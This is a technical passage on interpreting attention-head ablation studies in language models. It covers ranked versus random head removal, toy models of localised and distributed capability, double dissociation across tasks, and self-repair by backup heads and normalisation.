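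In their tests of intact models on HellaSwag without examples, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.2% of questions correctly, while its best single head chose the right answer 64.0% of the time. For the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 68.4% and 71.5%. The base model already had a head that did nearly as well as the whole tuned model, so tuning may mainly have improved the use of information that was already there. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, tuning raised both figures by less than 3 points.

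If tuning does make a model use such heads more, removing them should hurt the tuned version more. The closest paired test found the opposite, though for a different kind of head. When Cho and colleagues removed denoising heads from Qwen2.5-3B, with the right label among the examples, the gap was 6.1 points in the base model and 0.5 in the instruction-tuned version. A gap found in a base model may therefore not persist after tuning.

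In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) examined models trained to reason at length. They used a gradient-based method to find the set of components each model relies on for a task, and compared the sets from before and after post-training. They call a head emergent if it appears only in the later set.

The first test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on the written reasoning of a larger one. Replacing the outputs of about five to ten emergent heads with zeros lowered its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%. On AMC, an easier competition, the score fell from 66.2% to 59.0%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, a similar removal raised the AIME score from 40.0% to 53.3% and lowered the AMC score from 81.9% to 78.3%. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the smaller model's score fell by one problem and the larger model's rose by four.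 Since the models sampled their answers with some randomness, neither of these changes is strong evidence.

Park and colleagues compared these removals with removals of other selected heads, but not of random heads. In the smaller model, removing heads identified on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, reduced every score to zero. So the heads that emerge in post-training are not necessarily the ones a model depends on most. Without random removals, it is also unclear whether removing any ten heads would have lowered the model's AMC score as much.

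The number and location of emergent heads varied with the training method. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to imitate written solutions, many new heads emerged, mostly in the middle and late layers. About half appeared within the first 100 steps, and most remained until training ended. Removing about ten of these heads often brought scores close to zero. When Park and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, fewer heads emerged. These heads came and went as the reward fluctuated, and the final set overlapped little with the set from imitation. In Llama-3.2-1B, imitation produced emergent heads in the early and middle layers instead.

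All these scores measure how well a model works through mathematics problems, so they do not show how post-training affects few-shot accuracy on classification or reading comprehension. But they suggest that researchers should score the heads again after post-training instead of reusing the base model's ranking.

### Models that these tests leave out

Crosbie and Shutova, Yin and Steinhardt, Kapl and colleagues, and *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* all compare ranked with random removal on few-shot tasks. Their models have between 70 million and 20 billion parameters. The newest released model is Llama-3-8B, from April 2024. Kapl and colleagues' models are more recent, but they are small and exist only for research.

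Two other groups tested models outside this range. Yang and colleagues removed induction heads from a larger model, Llama-2-70B (2023), and Cho and colleagues tested a newer but small one, Qwen2.5-3B (September 2024). None of these six studies reports such a test on a model that is both larger than 20 billion parameters and newer than April 2024, or on a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length.

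Researchers outside a company can remove heads only from models whose weights are public. For closed models, the developers would have to run the experiment themselves or give others access to the weights.

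## What the gap shows about localised and distributed capability

The gap between ranked and random removal is a single number, so very different arrangements of heads can produce the same gap. A few toy models show which arrangements produce different gaps.

### Four toy models

Suppose that a model has 1,000 attention heads and answers 80% of questions correctly on a task with two answers, 30 points better than guessing. A researcher removes the ten heads that matter most, and then ten random heads instead. To keep the arithmetic simple, each head contributes a fixed number of points and the contributions add up. The 30 points can come from four arrangements:

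- Concentrated: ten heads contribute 3 points each, and nothing can replace them.
- Spread: 200 heads contribute 0.15 points each.
- Backed up: ten heads contribute 3 points each, but if they fail, ten other heads restore 95% of the loss.
- Shared: ten heads contribute 3 points each, to this task and to every other task.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last two columns show results from two further experiments. One measures accuracy on a second task, which also starts at 80%, after the ranked removal. The other removes ten more heads. In the backed-up model these are the backups, and in the other models they are the next ten in the ranking.

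| Toy model | Ranked removal | Random removal | Gap | Second task, ranked removal | Ten more heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 50.0 | 79.7 | 29.7 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Spread | 78.5 | 79.7 | 1.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 |
| Backed up | 78.5 | 80.0 | 1.5 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Shared | 50.0 | 79.7 | 29.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The gap is 29.7 points in both the concentrated model and the shared one, so it cannot distinguish them, but results on the second task can. The gaps in the spread and backed-up models differ by 0.3 points, or three questions in a thousand, which is too little to distinguish those models in practice. Removing more heads makes the difference between them clear.

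Random removal costs the concentrated and spread models the same 0.3 points on average, and this is no accident. If head $h$ contributes $c_h$ points and a researcher removes $k$ of $N$ heads, the expected gap is:

$$\text{Gap}=\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top }k}c_h\;-\;\frac{k}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N}c_h$$

The second term, the average loss from random removal, depends only on the heads' total contribution, not on how it is divided among them. The division does affect individual draws. In the concentrated model, about 90% of random draws cause no loss, and most of the rest lower accuracy by 3 points. In the spread model, nearly every draw lowers accuracy by less than 1 point.

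Medium-sized gaps are ambiguous too. If ten heads contribute 15 of the 30 points and the other 990 share the rest, the gap is 14.7 points. If ten heads contribute all 30 points and backups restore half the loss, the gap is 14.9 points. The 12.5-point gap that Crosbie and Shutova found on SUBJ after removing ten heads from Llama-3-8B could come from either arrangement.

### Removing the least important heads first

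Before researchers compared ranked with random removal, they mostly removed the lowest-ranked heads first. Michel and colleagues removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with those that had the lowest gradient scores. They could remove 20% of the heads from their translation model and 40% from BERT, or up to 60% from BERT on SST-2, without a noticeable fall in performance. When they removed more, performance dropped sharply.

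Bansal and colleagues did the same with OPT-66B in 2022. Average accuracy over 14 tasks changed little until they had removed about 70% of the heads (roughly 3,200 of 4,608), and zero-shot accuracy on WSC rose.

These results show that a model can do without many of its heads, but not that the remaining heads are specialised. In the spread model, only 200 of the 1,000 heads contribute to the task, so a researcher could remove the other 800 without losing accuracy, yet no small group of heads matters much. The number of heads removable without loss shows how many are idle or redundant on a task, but not how unequal the others are. OPT-66B still had almost 1,400 heads after the removals, which is far from a small set.

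Neither study compared its ranking with a random order. Michel and colleagues compared the gradient order only with the order from removing one head at a time, and Bansal and colleagues compared rankings from different tasks. If the heads' contributions to accuracy were additive, removing 70% of them at random would eliminate 70% of a model's advantage over guessing, on average. In a highly redundant model, the same removal might barely lower accuracy. Without a random-order comparison, readers cannot tell how much the ranking and how much redundancy explain why removing heads did little harm.

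Another experiment by Michel and colleagues comes closer to showing how evenly heads contribute. They repeated the pruning throughout the training of a small German-to-English translation model. When they pruned it after the first and second passes through the training data, its translation score fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, as it would if all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass onwards, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85% to 90% of its score, so the heads had become more unequal during training.

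There is also some evidence that OPT-66B relies on the same heads for many tasks. Bansal and colleagues pruned the model for MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems, using a ranking of heads averaged over their 14 other tasks. Accuracy stayed within 1 or 2 points of the result with MathQA's own ranking. With 70% of the heads removed, the averaged ranking preserved accuracy on ReCoRD better than ReCoRD's own ranking did. These results fit the shared model better than the concentrated one.

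### Testing other tasks

Removing random heads for comparison shows whether the chosen heads matter more than typical heads, but finding out whether they matter for one capability in particular requires testing a second task.

Bair and colleagues found that removing the top five heads for GSM8K's school mathematics problems from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on those problems by 40.6 points, while removing five random heads lowered it by 6.0. Removing the same top-ranked heads lowered scores on four general benchmarks, including BoolQ, by only 1.0 point on average. Removing five random heads lowered the BoolQ score by 0.5 points, so removing the mathematics heads harmed general ability little more than removing random ones did.

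The removed heads appear to serve mathematics, not just the writing of solutions. GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, while the general benchmarks only require it to choose an answer. But removing the same heads also lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on a separate arithmetic test with answer choices, and removing heads chosen on that test lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.2 points. Two heads accounted for most of the GSM8K loss. Bair and colleagues cite earlier work which found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

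Some capabilities were more concentrated than others within the same model. Removing the top five heads for a task lowered performance by 80.0 points on prompts that elicit swearing, but by only 18.3 on rhyming and 11.7 on programming. So "localised" or "distributed" describes a capability in a given model, not the model as a whole.

Bair and colleagues filtered out the universal heads before they ran the specificity test, so the remaining heads look more specialised than they would in the raw ranking. The universal heads are the closest real match to the shared model. Removing one of them lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63.4 on programming and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. Without that head, the model gave every option in a multiple-choice question an extremely low probability. On one set of programming problems, it always wrote the same prime-testing function,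 whatever the problem was. An importance score based only on mathematics would rank this head at the top, and removing it would produce a huge gap.

A head can also help a model handle a particular question format. In the two smaller Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, removing a single head lowered accuracy to the level of guessing on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Average accuracy on HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC-Challenge hardly changed. A researcher who tested only WMDP and BoolQ might conclude that the head stores dangerous knowledge, but the loss on MMLU suggests that it helps with a kind of multiple-choice question. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher needs a second task with the same format as the first.

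In *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test from neuroscience called double dissociation. Removing the heads for task A must harm A more than removing the heads for task B does, and the reverse must hold for B. This rules out the possibility that one set of heads is simply more damaging to remove, or that one task is more fragile.

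They trained BERT on five tasks at once, then, for each task, removed the 30% of its 144 heads with the highest gradient scores. The table shows accuracy in per cent. MNLI tests whether one text follows from another, QNLI tests whether one text answers another, QQP tests whether two questions mean the same, and AG News tests the topic of an article. The last column compares the result of removing the task's own heads with the average result of removing the other four sets. Both differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

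| Task | Intact | Random heads removed | Other tasks' heads removed | Own heads removed | Gap from random | Gap from other tasks' heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.9 | 80.7 | 64.3 | 58.2 | 22.5 | 6.1 |
| QQP | 87.6 | 85.4 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 16.0 | 4.6 |
| QNLI | 90.3 | 85.1 | 66.4 | 57.5 | 27.6 | 8.9 |
| AG News | 94.5 | 93.7 | 90.5 | 80.0 | 13.6 | 10.5 |
| SST-2 | 92.1 | 91.2 | 85.5 | 82.5 | 8.8 | 3.0 |

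Accuracy on every task fell most when Li and colleagues removed the heads chosen for that task, so the heads are specialised to some extent. But on four of the five tasks, removing heads chosen for other tasks produced about two thirds or more of the accuracy gap between removing the task's own heads and removing random ones. Most of the gap on those four tasks reflects heads that several tasks need. Only on AG News is the gap mainly specific to the task. Comparing ranked heads with random heads alone would not have shown this.

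For in-context learning, the most useful second task for comparison is often the same benchmark without examples, because the text, question and labels stay the same. In Crosbie and Shutova's BoolQ results, removing 3% of heads by rank lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy much more with ten examples than with none, which suggests that those heads matter specifically for in-context learning. Their RTE results are less clear.

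### When other components compensate

In the backed-up model, the ten heads alone perform the task until a researcher removes them. Real models behave partly like this. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each attention layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit (the score before the softmax) of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers replace the layer's output and let every later layer respond.

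For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal can also disrupt later layers. When a middle layer was removed, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some later attention layers contributed more than before, and some feed-forward blocks that normally lower the preferred answer's logit lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout does not explain the compensation.

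Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single heads on ordinary text, in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3 through self-repair. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

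Part of this repair comes from normalisation, not from other heads. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

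This equation applies to a head with no attention heads or feed-forward blocks after it. If the original logit is 15, the head adds 0.5 to it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, but treat this as a rough guide.

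Under the multiple-choice scoring that Crosbie and Shutova used, normalisation cannot correct a wrong answer, at least when each label is one token, because it multiplies both labels' scores by the same factor. Other components can keep the answer right by compensating for only part of what the removed heads contributed. Suppose the right label leads by 1.0 and the removed heads contributed 1.4 to that lead. Without compensation, the right label would trail by 0.4. If later components restore 70% of the loss, it still leads by 0.58, so accuracy does not change even though the intact model depended on those heads.

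Gong, Lu and colleagues measured how other heads compensate for removed ones in GPT-2 small (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026). The model had to complete sentences with the correct one of two names. Removing the three heads that mainly supply the name lowered the correct name's lead over the other only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight other heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the three heads but held the eight at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

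Backups also create a problem for ranking. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head on any score that measures single heads in the intact model. Their own score measures how much more a head $u$ matters once a set of heads $R$ is gone:

$$\text{growth}_u=\mathcal{E}\bigl(z_R-z_{R\cup\{u\}}\bigr)-\mathcal{E}\bigl(z_{\varnothing}-z_{\{u\}}\bigr)$$

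Here $z$ is the model's logits after the removal named below it, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much the model's predictions change. When one of the eight known backups was compared with one other head, this score ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model and 50% for guessing. The method was less precise elsewhere. Across 12 tests on four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the score and measured repair was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12.

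Backup heads may also explain why Llama-3-8B lost little accuracy on BoolQ until the removal went beyond the top ten heads. A researcher could test this by removing only the heads ranked 11th to 31st. If accuracy fell by about 8 points, the extra loss from the larger removal, those heads would matter even with the top ten in place. If it hardly fell, they would probably be backups for the top ten.

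Evidence on whether models compensate for lost induction heads is mixed. Rushing and Nanda noted informally that models did not seem to. But *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated only 4.7% of GPT-2-medium's gain from repeated text, and 3.6% of GPT-2-large's. Five heads are under 1% of the heads in GPT-2-large, so its other induction heads may have kept working as before, without any backup taking over.

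### Backups or released brakes

Removing a component sometimes causes only a small loss because the model depends on it only slightly. Rushing and Nanda give the example of one component that adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit and a later one that subtracts 0.7 in response, for a combined contribution of 0.3. If the first is removed, the second no longer subtracts, so the logit falls by 0.3. No other component has taken over, and the small loss correctly measures the first component's net contribution.

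Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that much apparent self-repair works this way. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, they found one or two feed-forward units that carried more than half of the signal for the answer, and they reduced that signal in steps. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal. In 52 of them, support for the right answer grew as the signal weakened. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between. A backup that switches on only after a failure should instead do nothing at first and then respond suddenly.

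The 81 components were mostly individual units whose output favours or suppresses words for true and false, so the proportions may not apply to attention heads in general. Ahmad and colleagues also tested heads in GPT-2 small on the two-name task, and seven of the ten they could test followed the same rule. This is consistent with Gong and colleagues' finding that removing more of the main heads increased the backups' response, because a head can already contribute a little in the intact model and contribute more as others are removed.

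Components often oppose each other even when none are removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. The reversal scales with the previous layer's output, so removing part of that output also removes some of its correction. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the compensation others measured there.

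Compensation can also make models of different sizes look more or less localised than they are. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the two-name task in six Pythia models. They removed enough of the heads that retrieve the name to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution, then traced what happened to that deficit:

$$H=D-R-B-N$$

The harm to the output, $H$, is the deficit $D$ minus three kinds of repair. $R$ comes from heads that normally suppress the name and now suppress it less, $B$ from all other heads and feed-forward blocks, and $N$ from the final normalisation. In Pythia-410M, the repairs added up to about 0.55, slightly more than the deficit of 0.5, so the output improved slightly. In Pythia-12B, about 0.38 of the 0.5 remained as harm. The smaller model had much more suppression that could be reduced, about 25% of the right name's lead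 compared with 5% in the larger model.

The same dependence on a few heads would therefore produce almost no gap in the small model and a clear one in the large model. This matters for Yin and Steinhardt's finding that the gap between function-vector and induction heads widens in larger models, and for the claim by Bair and colleagues that capabilities are more localised in larger models. The results from Bair and colleagues are uneven. On GSM8K, removing five heads lowered scores by 22.8, 40.8 and 40.6 points in the three Llama models, in order of size, but by 31.7, 60.5 and 23.3 points in the three Qwen models. Gupta and colleagues studied one narrow task, and no one has measured repair in the same way on few-shot benchmarks.

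### Necessary heads and the rest of the model

Even when a large gap shows that a model needs certain heads, those heads may not be enough. When Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly, so they concluded that the task-specific heads are necessary but not sufficient. One reason is that these heads cannot work without the universal heads, which the model needs to process text. The test is also harsh, because removing most heads puts the remaining ones in conditions that did not occur in training.

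Adding a head's output where it is missing is a less disruptive way to test sufficiency. Todd and colleagues did this by adding a function vector to GPT-J. The vector was often enough to trigger a simple task without examples, such as giving a word's opposite, but the rest of GPT-J still had to produce the answer.

Removing heads also leaves every feed-forward block in place. In a film review, attention heads can carry information from "quick-witted" to the end of the prompt, but much of the processing that identifies the word as praise may happen in feed-forward blocks. If accuracy collapses after heads are removed, the model may still contain that knowledge but have no way to carry it to the end of the prompt and use it in the answer. The gap comes from comparing heads with other heads, so it cannot show how much of a capability lies outside them.

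Bansal and colleagues also removed feed-forward blocks from OPT-66B, starting with the least important. Average accuracy began to fall after they removed about 20% of the blocks when the prompt contained no examples, and after only 10% when it did. The model could lose 70% of its heads, but heads are much smaller: one feed-forward block has about 680 million parameters, as many as 144 heads. Without examples, the model could lose about 15.7 billion parameters in heads and 8.5 billion in feed-forward blocks, a less than twofold difference.

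### Why a large gap is still causal evidence

A large gap between ranked and random removal is still informative, because most of these ambiguities concern small gaps. Backups, redundant heads and poor rankings all make a gap smaller, so they can't explain a large one. If accuracy collapses when researchers remove a few highly ranked heads and change nothing else, but removing other heads has little effect, then the model's accuracy depended on the highly ranked heads.

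Other problems can inflate a gap, but researchers can test for them with a different replacement value, a layer-matched control, more random draws and a second task. The five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B pass several of these tests. Removing them does similar damage whether their outputs are replaced with zeros or with means. It does far more damage than removing random heads, and it hardly affects scores on the general benchmarks.

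The size of the removed set also matters. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removing one group of heads from Pythia-2.8B eliminated 97.1% of the model's gain from repeated text, while removing equally many of the other heads eliminated 2.9%, a gap of 94 points. The model clearly depended on this group, but the capability was hardly localised, because the group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. When half of the control set came from the group itself, to match its layers, removing the control set eliminated 90.5% of the gain, and the gap fell to about 7 points.

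A large loss from removing a few heads can also show that a capability isn't spread evenly across many heads. On SUBJ, removing ten heads reduced Llama-3-8B's advantage over guessing by 57%. If $n$ heads contributed equally and their contributions added up, removing ten could reduce the advantage by at most $10/n$, so $n$ could be no more than about 17. With 200 such heads, the loss would be at most 5%. The SUBJ result therefore rules out the simple form of the spread model, but not an uneven spread in which these ten heads contribute most and hundreds of others contribute a little. The limit of 17 would also be too low if the ten heads mattered mainly because many later heads depended on their output.
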